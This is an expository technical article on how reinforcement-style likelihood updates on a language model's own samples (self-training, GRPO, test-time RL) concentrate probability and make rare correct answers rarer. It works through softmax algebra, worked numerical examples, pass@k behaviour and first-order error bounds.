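# When Training on a Model's Own Samples Makes a Rare Correct Answer Rarer

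## What is a likelihood update on a model's own samples?

A language model assigns a probability to every text that could follow a prompt. When the prompt is a question, the model produces a response by drawing tokens (roughly, word fragments) one at a time according to their probabilities. Many current training methods draw a batch of these responses, give each a weight, and change the model so that responses with a positive weight become more likely. This is a likelihood update on the model's own samples. Such updates have made models a good deal better at mathematics and programming. They also tend to cause mode concentration, in which probability moves towards one or a few answers, and a correct answer that the model rarely gives can become even rarer.

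The idea is older than language models. In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) described a family of rules called REINFORCE for networks that produce random outputs and receive a numerical reward. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning on questions with known answers, then trained it on the attempts that ended correctly. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against other responses to the same question. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (April 2025) replaced the known answers with the model's own majority vote, a method called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). According to *MS-TTRL* (2026), most later versions of TTRL still rely on how often the model gives an answer.

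### From responses to answers

A response to a mathematics question can run to thousands of tokens, while the answer at the end of it may be a single number. Two responses that reason differently and both end in 42 share an answer. So the probability of an answer is a sum:

p(answer) = the sum of the probabilities of all responses that end in that answer

An answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that give it, so an answer with probability 0.3 may consist of an enormous number of very improbable responses. The dominant answer is the one with the highest probability. An answer is rare if its probability is small compared with one over the batch size. For a batch of 64, one over the batch size is about 0.016, so an answer with probability 0.001 is rare and an answer with probability 0.1 is not.

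Most of the mathematics of the subject uses a simplified model of one question, the tabular softmax model. Each possible answer i has its own adjustable score z_i, called a logit, and its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities (the log-odds). *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) uses this model to study TTRL.

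The simplification leaves out three important features of real training. First, a real model uses the same parameters for every answer and every question, so an update on one question also shifts the probabilities of answers to other questions. Second, a real update acts on the tokens of one particular response. The tabular model assumes that all responses with the same answer move together, but how far the update carries over to those other responses is an empirical question. Third, real training passes the gradient through an optimizer. Zuo and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter according to past gradients, so the logits do not simply move along the gradient.

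### The update rule

Suppose the model has sampled answer y, and training is to make y more likely. The logarithm of its probability is

log p_y = z_y − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The derivative of this with respect to z_i is 1 − p_i if i is the sampled answer and −p_i if it is any other. Written as a vector, the gradient is e(y) − p, where e(y) has a 1 in the place of answer y and 0 everywhere else. Now take a batch of N samples, give sample k the weight w_k, average, and multiply by a step size η:

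**Δz = (η/N) · Σ_k w_k (e(y_k) − p)**

Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh give the one-sample version, with reward minus average reward as the weight, under the name "gradient bandit algorithm". (A bandit, in this literature, is a decision problem with a fixed list of choices and a reward for each.) It often helps to group the samples by answer. If W_i is the total weight on samples that gave answer i, and W is the total weight in the batch, the rule becomes

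Δz_i = (η/N) · (W_i − W·p_i)

The rule assumes that the samples come from the current p. Many practical methods draw a large set of responses and then take several steps on it, so the later steps use samples from an older p. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the number of steps between fresh draws as a setting, S. With S = 1 the algorithm is REINFORCE, and with larger S it resembles STaR and related methods.

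*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of training, but its formulas for a single batch differ from the ones here. It counts each distinct sampled answer once and multiplies that answer's logit change by its current probability p_i, whereas the rule above gives an answer more weight the more often it appears in the batch.

### What the weight decides

Take the request "name a prime number between 20 and 30". There are two correct answers, 23 and 29. Say the model gives 27, which is wrong, with probability 0.6, 23 with probability 0.3 and 29 with probability 0.1. A batch of four comes out as 27, 27, 23, 29. The same batch then produces very different updates (the last three columns are in units of η):

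| Method | Weights on 27, 27, 23, 29 | Logit of 27 | Logit of 23 | Logit of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-training | 1, 1, 1, 1 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.15 |
| Correct samples only | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −0.30 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Correctness minus group mean | −½, −½, +½, +½ | −0.25 | +0.125 | +0.125 |
| GRPO, correctness reward | −1, −1, +1, +1 | −0.50 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Agreement with the majority | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +0.20 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
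| GRPO, majority reward (TTRL) | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

**Plain self-training** gives every sample a weight of 1. *DeepSeekMath* describes training methods by their data source and gradient coefficient, and ordinary fine-tuning on human-selected text has a coefficient of 1. Plain self-training keeps that coefficient but replaces the text with the model's own output, as does the recursive training studied in research on model collapse. In the table, 29 gains probability only because it happened to make up a quarter of this batch, though it makes up a tenth of the model's output.

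**Rejection-sampling fine-tuning** gives correct samples a weight of 1 and drops the rest. It needs a verifier, an outside check that scores correct answers 1 and wrong ones 0. Zelikman and colleagues point out that a policy gradient (the gradient of expected reward) filters samples the same way when the reward is 1 or 0, because a reward of 0 removes the sample's term. Implementations usually average over the M samples they keep instead of all N, which multiplies the step by N/M without changing its direction.

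STaR departs from the rule in four ways. It decodes greedily, taking the most likely token each time, so it produces one response per question instead of a range of responses. It takes many gradient steps on the same data. It restarts from the original model each round. When the model gets a question wrong, STaR gives it the correct answer as a hint and trains on the reasoning it then produces, as if there had been no hint. These hints can add answers to the training data that the model would almost never have sampled.

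**REINFORCE and GRPO** use an advantage as the weight: the reward minus a baseline. Williams proved that if the baseline does not depend on the sampled output, and all parameters share one step size, the average update equals the step size times the gradient of expected reward. GRPO takes the mean reward of the group as its baseline and then divides by the group's standard deviation. With a verifier and a fraction q of the group correct, the mean is q and the standard deviation is √(q(1−q)), so

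weight of a correct sample = √((1−q)/q), weight of a wrong sample = −√(q/(1−q))

If one sample in 64 is correct, its weight is about 7.9. If the samples are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

The group mean breaks Williams's condition, since each sample's own reward makes up 1/N of it. Before the division by the standard deviation, this only makes the average update slightly shorter, at 1 − 1/N times the true gradient. The division matters more, because it rescales each batch by a number that depends on the samples in it. The full GRPO objective also averages over the tokens of a response, limits how far a token's probability can move, and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The limit has no effect when there is only one update per batch of samples, as in *DeepSeekMath*.

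TTRL gives a reward of 1 to samples that agree with the most frequent answer in the batch and 0 to the others. Zuo and colleagues drew 64 responses per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them with GRPO. Training without labels raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 questions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent. For some other models, they sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens, so those batches were already more concentrated than the model's own distribution.

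In the prime-number example, the last row of the table is the exact reverse of the GRPO row with a verifier, because the majority answer is wrong. The majority answer can also vary by chance from one finite batch to the next. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this variation from the error that arises when the model's overall majority answer is wrong. Drawing more samples per question reduces only the variation.

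### Three ways to lose an answer

People who say that training "loses" a rare correct answer may mean any of three events, and they come apart easily.

In the simplest sense, a correct answer becomes rarer when its probability falls. Suppose training changes the prime-number model's probabilities for 27, 23 and 29 from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The probability of 29 has halved, but its share of the total probability of correct answers is still a quarter (0.1 out of 0.4 before training, 0.05 out of 0.20 after).

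Now suppose training goes well and the model ends at 0.20, 0.68 and 0.12. The probability of 29 has risen from 0.10 to 0.12, but its share among the correct answers has dropped from 25 to 15 per cent. This is an improvement for someone who needs any prime, but a loss for someone who wants a variety of solutions. Plyusov and colleagues show that an update can also have a worse result, raising the total probability of correct answers while lowering the probability of the correct answers missing from the batch.

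An answer can also stop appearing in samples. The chance that N independent samples all miss an answer of probability p is (1−p)^N. At p = 0.01, a batch of 64 misses the answer 53 per cent of the time and a batch of 8 misses it 92 per cent of the time, even without any training. An answer whose probability has fallen from 0.3 to 0.1 still appears in 99.9 per cent of batches of 64. So absence from a batch is weak evidence that an answer has lost probability. But absence still matters because, as Hwang and Hwang note, a verifier that picks among the samples cannot recover a correct answer that is missing from them.

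### What pass@k measures

The usual way to look for such losses is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took the measure from earlier work on program synthesis and gave it its standard estimator. Draw n samples, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

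where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With one correct sample in 200, the estimate of pass@100 is exactly 0.5. The tempting shortcut, putting the observed rate of 1/200 into 1 − (1−q)^k, gives 0.39, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. Their model Codex solved 28.8 per cent of their programming problems with one sample each and 70.2 per cent with 100. The best temperature also changes with k: for one of their smaller models it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A comparison at a single temperature can therefore flatter one of the two measures.

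For a single question whose correct answers have total probability q, pass@k is 1 − (1−q)^k. This goes up whenever q goes up, whatever k is. On one question, then, pass@1 cannot rise while pass@100 falls. Over a set of questions it can. The average of pass@k is, as *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) puts it, the proportion of problems the model can solve within k tries, and training may help on some problems and hurt on others. Two questions are enough:

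| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct sample, question 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Chance of a correct sample, question 2 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Average pass@1 | 0.275 | 0.476 |
| Average pass@3 | 0.509 | 0.501 |
| Average pass@100 | 0.997 | 0.548 |

The trained model is far better with one sample and slightly worse with three. For someone who has a verifier and can take 100 samples, it has lost nearly half its value. Real models can show the same reversal. When Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, its average pass@1 on mathematics rose from 10.9 to 37.3 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 70.5 to 64.1 per cent.

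Pass@k depends on the total probability of all correct answers to a question, so it cannot detect a shift in probability from one correct answer, 29, to another, 23. A fall in pass@k at large k means that the correct answers to some questions have become less likely as a group. This can happen when each question has only one correct answer.

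## What does one update do to an answer missing from the batch?

An update can change the probability of an answer that the model did not sample, because the probabilities of all answers must sum to one. If training raises the logit of 27 in the prime-number example, 29 becomes less likely even if its logit doesn't change. This effect has an exact formula in the tabular softmax model.

### The exact change

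Suppose an update adds Δz_j to the logit of each answer j. The numerator of p_i grows by a factor exp(Δz_i), and each term in the denominator grows by its own factor exp(Δz_j). Dividing top and bottom by the old denominator gives

new p_i = p_i exp(Δz_i) / Σ_j p_j exp(Δz_j)

and so

**change in log p_i = Δz_i − log( Σ_j p_j exp(Δz_j) )**

This holds for a step of any size. The first term is the change in answer i's logit. The second, the normalisation term, is the same for every answer, so an answer gains probability only if its logit rises by more than this term.

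In plain self-training, the update rule becomes Δz_i = η(c_i − p_i), where c_i is the share of the batch that gave answer i. A missing answer has c_i = 0, so its logit changes by −ηp_i. For an answer with probability 0.001 and a step size of 1, the logit falls by only 0.001. The change in a rare missing answer's probability therefore depends almost entirely on the normalisation term, and so on which answers the batch did contain.

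### When a missing answer loses

For small steps the normalisation term is close to Σ_j p_j Δz_j, which works out as η(Σ_j p_j c_j − S2). Here S2 is the collision probability Σ_j p_j², the chance that two independent samples give the same answer. For a missing answer this leaves

change in log p_i ≈ η (S2 − p_i − Σ_j p_j c_j)

so, to first order, it loses probability when

**p_i + Σ_j p_j c_j > S2**

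The sum on the left is the average, over the samples in the batch, of the probability the model gave each sample's answer. Its expected value over all the batches the model could have drawn is S2. A missing answer therefore loses probability whenever the batch is typical or leans towards common answers more than usual. It gains probability only if the batch has unusually many uncommon answers.

By Jensen's inequality, the exact normalisation term is never smaller than its approximation, Σ_j p_j Δz_j, so an answer that meets the loss condition loses probability at any step size. With a large step, an answer that fails the condition can also lose probability.

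Since S2 can't exceed the largest probability, a batch containing only the dominant answer lowers the probability of every other answer. The dominant answer's own probability always falls when it is missing from the batch. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, proved both results to first order for a batch of one. They were studying on-policy distillation, where a student model generates text and a teacher model scores each token. They call S2 minus the sampled token's probability the "watershed". After an update with positive weight, unsampled tokens with probabilities above the watershed become less likely, and those below it become more likely.

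Take three answers with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, so that S2 is 0.555, and a step size of 1:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| After a batch of answer 1 only | 0.796 | 0.164 | 0.040 |
| After a batch of answer 2 only | 0.376 | 0.573 | 0.051 |

In the first batch, the logits change by +0.30, −0.25 and −0.05. The sum Σ_j p_j exp(Δz_j) is 1.187, and its logarithm, the normalisation term, is 0.172. Log p_3 therefore changes by −0.05 − 0.172 = −0.222, and the probability of answer 3 falls from 0.050 to 0.040. The normalisation term accounts for more than three quarters of the drop in log p_3.

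In the second batch the logits change by −0.70, +0.75 and −0.05. The sum is now 0.924, with a logarithm of −0.079, and log p_3 rises by 0.029. Answer 1 has lost so much probability that a little of it reaches answer 3. So "missing means losing" is not a law. (The first-order formula puts this gain at 0.255, about nine times too high, because a step of 1 is far too large for it.)

Even here answer 3 falls further behind answer 2, with the odds of answer 2 over answer 3 rising from 5 to about 11. According to *Forking* (2026), which deals with models that train repeatedly on the same data, a step on one sampled continuation C multiplies its odds against an unseen continuation u by exactly exp(η(1 − p_C + p_u)). This factor is always greater than 1, and here it is exp(0.8), or about 2.2. In a mixed batch, however, the odds of a sampled answer over an unseen one can fall if the sampled answer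 appears less often than its probability would suggest.

In this example, when steps are small, a batch that misses answer 3 makes it more likely only if answer 1 makes up less than about 57 per cent of the batch. Among batches that miss answer 3, about 13 per cent of those with 8 samples meet this condition, compared with well under 1 per cent of those with 64.

### The average loss from a miss

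Consider only the batches that miss answer i. Each of their samples gives some other answer j with probability p_j/(1 − p_i), so the average of Σ_j p_j c_j is (S2 − p_i²)/(1 − p_i). Putting this into the first-order formula and collecting terms gives

**average loss in log p_i ≈ η p_i (1 − 2p_i + S2) / (1 − p_i)**

S2 is at least p_i², so the bracket is at least (1 − p_i)² and the average loss is always positive. The loss per miss doesn't depend on the batch size. It is 0.077η for answer 3 above. For a rare answer it is close to ηp_i(1 + S2), which lies between ηp_i and 2ηp_i.

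The same calculation covers batches in which answer i appears k times:

average change in log p_i ≈ η (k/N − p_i)(1 − 2p_i + S2) / (1 − p_i)

When k = 1 and the answer is rare, this is a gain of roughly η/N, or up to twice that if the model is very concentrated. When N = 1 as well, the gain is η(1 − 2p_i + S2), which Zhang and colleagues derived for a sampled token.

For an answer with probability 0.001, a batch of 64 and a collision probability of 0.5, each miss lowers log p_i by about 0.0015η on average. A single appearance raises it by about 0.022η, roughly 15 times as much, but 94 per cent of batches miss the answer. So log p_i typically goes through long runs of small decreases with an occasional much larger increase. To first order, the decreases and increases cancel when averaged over all batches, because the average of k/N is p_i.

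When an answer loses probability, the next batch is also more likely to miss it. When answer 3 falls from 0.050 to 0.040, the chance that a batch of 8 misses it rises from 66 to 72 per cent. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) describes the same feedback in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the general name for training on verifier scores. As a correct solution becomes rare, both its chance of appearing in a batch and its expected contribution to the gradient approach zero.

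### What changes when samples have rewards

With general weights, one update changes the logit of a missing answer by −(η/N)·W·p_i, where W is the total weight in the batch. GRPO's weights sum to zero, so the missing answer's logit doesn't change, and its probability changes only through the normalisation term. That term is the same for all answers, so the probability of every missing answer changes by the same factor, whether the answer is right or wrong.

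The factor can be above or below 1. Suppose half the batch gave answer 1 and half gave answer 2, again with η = 1. If answer 1 is correct and answer 2 is wrong, the GRPO update raises the first logit by 0.5 and lowers the second by 0.5, and the probability of answer 3 falls from 0.050 to 0.037. If answer 2 is correct and answer 1 is wrong, the signs of the logit changes are reversed, and the probability of answer 3 rises to 0.056. Both results are the same whether or not answer 3 is correct.

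A negative weight can also make a missing answer less likely, even while raising its logit. Suppose the batch is a single sample of answer 2 with weight −1. The logits of answers 1, 2 and 3 change by +0.70, −0.75 and +0.05. Answer 3's probability still falls, to 0.033, because the logit of answer 1, the dominant answer, rises by much more. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. Pushing one answer down mainly raises the most probable answer, and the larger softmax denominator then lowers the other probabilities. In this example, penalizing answer 2 lowers answer 3's probability more than rewarding answer 1 did.

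### The frozen-logit decay law

Two published models of this step reach bleaker conclusions about missing answers, and their assumptions account for much of the difference. The simpler one is a decay law from Hong, Yu and Pan (2026), in *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search*. If the batch misses a response, they write, its probability changes to

new p = p / (1 + α), where α = Σ p(y)·(exp(R(y)/β) − 1) over the sampled responses y

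R is the reward, and β sets how strongly the method penalises movement away from a reference model. The law follows from the exact identity when Δz is R/β for every sampled response and 0 for every other response. With rewards of 1 and 0, α is positive whenever the batch contains at least one correct response, so every response missing from the batch loses probability.

The algebra is right, but the conclusion follows largely from the assumptions. In this model some logits rise and none fall, so the denominator can only grow. The log-likelihood update lowers the logits of missing answers, and in plain self-training it lowers the logit of a missing dominant answer most, which is how answer 3 gained in the example above. After the batch containing only answer 2, the decay law with R/β = 1 would lower answer 3's probability to 0.035, while the log-likelihood update raises it to 0.051. The two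 step sizes aren't equivalent, but the directions differ whatever the value of R/β.

The decay law keeps the logits of missing answers fixed, which describes GRPO fairly well because GRPO's weights sum to zero. But the law leaves out the negative weights GRPO gives to wrong samples, which can shrink the softmax denominator and so raise a missing answer's probability. The law also raises a sampled response's logit by R/β whether the response appeared once or fifty times.

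Hong and colleagues apply the law to whole responses and assume that training on one response does not arbitrarily boost others. A particular thousand-token response will be missing from almost every batch, even if it ends in the dominant answer. The law therefore predicts decay for almost all responses, whether their answers are common or rare, so the decay of one response is weak evidence that its answer is becoming rarer.

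### A model that weights answers by their probability

The other model comes from Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, and Plyusov and colleagues extended it. Its objective adds up reward times probability over the distinct answers in the batch and divides by N. Differentiating gives

Δz_i = (η/N) · p_i · (R_i − S_R)

where R_i is 0 for a missing answer and S_R is the sum of p_j R_j over the distinct sampled answers. When S_R is positive, the logits of missing answers fall.

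Liu and colleagues used this to find the change in the total probability of correct answers. Raising the sampled correct answers and lowering the sampled wrong ones both help the total, but the missing answers add a term that can have either sign. Plyusov and colleagues then asked what happens to Q_u, the total probability of the correct answers missing from the batch. Their Proposition 3.2 gives

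change in Q_u = (η/N) · [ −S_R·U_c − Q_u·D ]

D = (R_c − S_R)·A + (R_w − S_R)·B − S_R·U

R_c and R_w are the rewards for correct and wrong answers. A, B, U and U_c are sums of squared probabilities: A over the sampled correct answers, B over the sampled wrong ones, U over all the missing ones and U_c over the missing correct ones. The first term in the brackets, which they call direct drift, comes from the fall in the missing answers' own logits. The second comes from normalisation. The two terms correspond to the two parts of the softmax identity, to first order and summed over the missing correct answers.

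Suppose answers 1 and 3 are correct (reward 1), answer 2 is wrong (reward 0), and the batch contains only answers 1 and 2. Then S_R is 0.70. The total probability of a correct answer rises by 0.069η/N, but the probability of answer 3 falls by 0.0068η/N. Direct drift accounts for about a quarter of this fall and normalisation for the rest.

The GRPO example above shows the same pattern without relying on this model. When answer 1 was correct and answer 2 was wrong, the probability of answer 1 rose from 0.70 to 0.85, while that of answer 3 fell from 0.05 to 0.037. If answer 3 is also correct, the total probability of a correct answer rose from 0.75 to 0.89.

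The factor p_i changes the size of the effects. The log-likelihood update already reflects an answer's probability through how often the answer appears, and the surrogate objective (a simpler stand-in for the real one) multiplies by that probability again. A rare answer appears in only about a fraction Np_i of batches, and its term then carries another factor of p_i, so its average contribution is proportional to p_i² instead of p_i. Liu and colleagues describe the estimate as unbiased, but it is biased when the samples are drawn from the model.

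GRPO's actual objective uses the ratio of new to old token probabilities. At the start of an update, the gradient of that ratio equals the gradient of the log-probability, without the surrogate's extra factor of p_i. For an answer with probability 0.001, the surrogate makes the direct push from a correct sample about a thousand times too weak, so it does not reliably show how much a rare correct answer gains when the model samples it. GRPO also has no direct drift, because its weights sum to zero.

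Liu and colleagues conclude from their equation that the total probability of correct answers should rise if the batch is large enough. An answer's expected contribution to the sum of squares over missing answers is p²(1 − p)^N, so the uncertain term shrinks as the batch grows. Their simulation supported this conclusion. It had 128,000 possible tokens, of which 10,000 were correct, and every correct token gained probability when the batches were very large. However, the simulation used the same surrogate, so it could not reveal any error that the factor p_i introduces.

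For the rarest answers, "enough samples" can mean a very large number. An answer with probability 0.001 is missing from 60 per cent of batches of 512, and one with probability 0.0001 is missing from 95 per cent. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026), which reuses the equation, objects to simply increasing N for this reason.

### How often an update misses a rare correct answer

Since GRPO learns nothing from a batch that is all correct or all wrong, the updates that can harm a rare correct answer are the active ones, with both kinds of sample, that happen to miss it. Plyusov and colleagues work out how common these are in their Lemma 3.1. Let μ be the chance that a sample is correct, and τ the chance that it falls in some rare set of correct responses, such as all those that give one rare answer. All N samples miss the rare set with probability (1 − τ)^N. From this, subtract the two cases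 in which the model learns nothing: every sample is correct but outside the rare set, or every sample is wrong. The result is

**P(active and misses the rare set) = (1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N**

For a success rate of 0.5 and a rare set with probability 0.01:

| Batch size N | Chance that the update is active | Chance that the batch misses the rare set | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
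| 8 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The last column rises and then falls because the two columns before it move in opposite directions at different speeds. Going from 2 samples to 8 nearly doubles the chance of an active update but hardly improves the chance of finding the rare set. The last column peaks at 0.917 when N = 7. Beyond that, almost every update is already active, so extra samples only help to find the rare set.

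The position of the peak depends on how hard the question is. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) gives the chance that a batch of 8 contains both correct and wrong samples as 99 per cent at a success rate of 0.5 and 66 per cent at 0.125, so small batches are idle more often on the harder question. If the rare set still makes up 2 per cent of the correct probability, the peak moves from 7 samples to 30.

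Plyusov and colleagues take the curve to mean that small batches can preserve rare answers by leaving the model unchanged. That conclusion depends on holding the number of updates fixed. If the budget for this question is instead fixed at 256 samples, and probabilities stay roughly constant, batches of 2 allow 128 updates, of which about 63 are active and miss the rare set. Batches of 8 allow 32 updates, with about 29 active misses, and batches of 32 allow 8 updates, with about 6. When active misses are counted per sample, the rising part of the curve disappears, and the smallest batches produce the most.

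## When is the first-order approximation accurate?

The first-order formula for a missing answer replaces the normalisation term, log(Σ_j p_j exp(Δz_j)), with the average logit change, Σ_j p_j Δz_j. For the batch containing only answer 2, this made the estimated gain of answer 3 about nine times too large. In the tabular softmax model, the error always has the same sign, and its size has a simple upper bound.

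### The second-order term

Let m be the mean of the logit changes and v their variance, both weighted by the current probabilities:

m = Σ_j p_j Δz_j, v = Σ_j p_j (Δz_j − m)²

A Taylor expansion gives

**log(Σ_j p_j exp(Δz_j)) = m + v/2 + remainder**

For small steps, m is proportional to η, v to η² and the remainder to η³. The first-order approximation keeps only m, so

change in log p_i = (Δz_i − m) − v/2 − remainder

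The first-order approximation neglects terms that are the same for every answer, so they cancel when we compare two answers. The log-odds of answer i over answer j change by exactly Δz_i − Δz_j, whatever the step size. The approximation can only be wrong about whether an answer gains or loses probability overall.

A small step size η is not enough to make the first-order approximation accurate if the sample weights are large. Papers often write the neglected part as O(η²), which leaves out its dependence on the weights. In the distillation analysis in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, the weight A is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for the sampled token to the student's. The remainder is of order η²A², which reduces to O(η²) only if A is fixed. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it a probability of one in a million, A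 is about −13, and the second-order term is about 170 times as large as it would be with a weight of 1.

### Two bounds on the error

By Jensen's inequality, the normalisation term is never smaller than m, so the exact change in log p_i never exceeds the first-order prediction. **When the predicted change is negative, log p_i falls by at least the predicted amount at any step size.**

A predicted gain needs a limit on the error. Imagine applying the update gradually, and let v_t be the variance of the logit changes under the model's probabilities after a fraction t of the update. The second derivative of log(Σ_j p_j exp(tΔz_j)) with respect to t is v_t, so

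error = ∫ (1 − t) v_t dt, with t running from 0 to 1

Let r be the largest logit change minus the smallest. A quantity confined to an interval of width r has a variance of at most r²/4, and the factor 1 − t integrates to one half. This gives Hoeffding's lemma:

**0 ≤ predicted change − exact change ≤ r²/8**

So a predicted gain is certain to be real if it is larger than r²/8. The three-answer example, with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, satisfies both bounds:

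| Change in log p of answer 3 | Batch of answer 1, η = 1 | Batch of answer 2, η = 1 | Batch of answer 2, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order prediction | −0.195 | +0.255 | +0.0255 |
| With the second-order term | −0.224 | +0.060 | +0.0235 |
| Exact change | −0.222 | +0.029 | +0.0235 |
| Error of the first-order prediction | 0.027 | 0.226 | 0.0020 |
| Upper limit on that error, r²/8 | 0.038 | 0.263 | 0.0026 |

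In the middle column, the logit changes run from −0.70 to +0.75, so r is 1.45. The predicted gain of 0.255 is just below the limit of 0.263, so the bound doesn't guarantee a gain, even though answer 3 does become more likely. The predicted gain is proportional to η and the limit to η², so the bound guarantees a gain at any step size below 0.97. Above about 1.12, answer 3 loses probability, even though the gain predicted by the first-order formula keeps growing with η.

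The second-order formula is more accurate in all three columns, but its error can have either sign. With the batch of answer 1, the model becomes more concentrated during the step, so the variance falls and the correction v/2 is too large. With the batch of answer 2, probability moves towards the answer with the unusual logit change, so the variance rises and v/2 is too small.

The bounds also limit the error for any batch. In plain self-training, r is at most 2η, so the error is at most η²/2. In GRPO, if a fraction q of the batch is correct, no logit changes by more than η√(q(1−q)), which is at most η/2. So r is at most η, and the error is at most η²/8. A single correct sample in 64 has a weight of 7.9, but after division by 64 it raises the correct answer's logit by only about 0.12η.

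The error also equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the old probabilities to the new ones, Σ_j p_j log(p_j / new p_j). Substituting the exact change into this sum gives the normalisation term minus m. We can therefore estimate the error by sampling from the model before the update and averaging the fall in the samples' log-probability. Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, approximate this divergence for language models by a quadratic form, which in the tabular model is v/2. In their experiments, GRPO collapsed when they raised the learning rate and reduced the batch size, but training stayed stable when they left out the samples that contributed most to sudden shifts, typically fewer than 8 per cent of tokens.

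### Probabilities, log-probabilities and averages

The same first-order reasoning gives an approximation for p_i itself:

new p_i ≈ p_i (1 + Δz_i − m)

This formula and the one for log p_i always agree on whether an answer gains or loses, but their sizes differ. After the batch of answer 2 with η = 1:

| Method | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.376 | 0.573 | 0.051 | 1.000 |
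| First order in p | 0.424 | 0.514 | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| First order in log p, converted to p | 0.472 | 0.718 | 0.065 | 1.254 |

The approximation in log p overstates every probability, by Jensen's inequality. The approximation in p has no such guarantee, because it keeps the total at one and so must understate some answers if it overstates others. To second order, it understates an answer whose logit change is more than one standard deviation from the mean, which here is answer 2. For a large enough step, it can give a negative probability.

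Another choice is whether to average over possible batches before or after applying the softmax. Suppose answer 2 is the only correct answer, and training draws one sample at a time, with a weight of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Three quarters of the samples then change nothing, and the rest produce the update in the middle column of the earlier table. With η = 1, there are two ways to describe the average effect on answer 3:

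- **Averaging first:** the average logit changes are −0.175, +0.1875 and −0.0125. Applying them in a single update raises log p_3 by 0.051.
- **Averaging afterwards:** log p_3 rises by 0.029 a quarter of the time and otherwise stays the same, so the average rise is 0.007.

Averaging first gives a result seven times too large because it removes the sampling noise, which contributes to v. With η = 0.1 the two figures are 0.0063 and 0.0059. A larger batch also narrows the gap, because the noise's contribution to v is proportional to 1/N.

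### From one step to many

The approximation can predict the first step well and still be inaccurate over many steps. Suppose training takes ten steps of size 0.1 on the batch of answer 2, computing a new gradient each time. The first step raises log p_3 by 0.0235, close to the predicted 0.0255. Multiplying that prediction by ten gives 0.255, but the actual rise after ten steps is only 0.042. The effect on answer 3 changes sign as answer 2 becomes more common, so answer 3 loses probability from the seventh step onwards.

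Most of the discrepancy comes from using the starting probabilities throughout. If we recompute the first-order prediction before each step and add up the results, we get 0.058. The remaining error of 0.016 is the sum of ten second-order errors, one from each step. Taking 100 steps of size 0.01 would reduce it to roughly a tenth of its size, because there would be ten times as many errors, each about a hundredth as large.

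This improvement with smaller steps depends on the expected drift, the average change over all batches that could have been drawn. The drift is proportional to η at each step, and over n steps it adds up to something of order ηn. Sampling noise partly cancels and grows as η√n, while the second-order terms grow as η²n. With η = 0.01, one sample per update and all constants set to 1:

| Steps taken | Drift | Sampling noise | Second-order terms |
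|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

After 100 steps, the drift is far larger than the other two. By 10,000 steps, it would usually have brought the model close to the point it leads toward, where the drift shrinks. But if the drift is zero, as it is for the logits in plain self-training, the second-order terms become the leading part of the average change in the probabilities. A first-order calculation then gives no information about which answers gain in the long run.

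Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* about how training changes the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. If rewards are random and unrelated to the answers, and the limits on how far probabilities can move have no effect, the first-order term in the change in entropy is zero, leaving an O(η²) term whose sign they don't specify.

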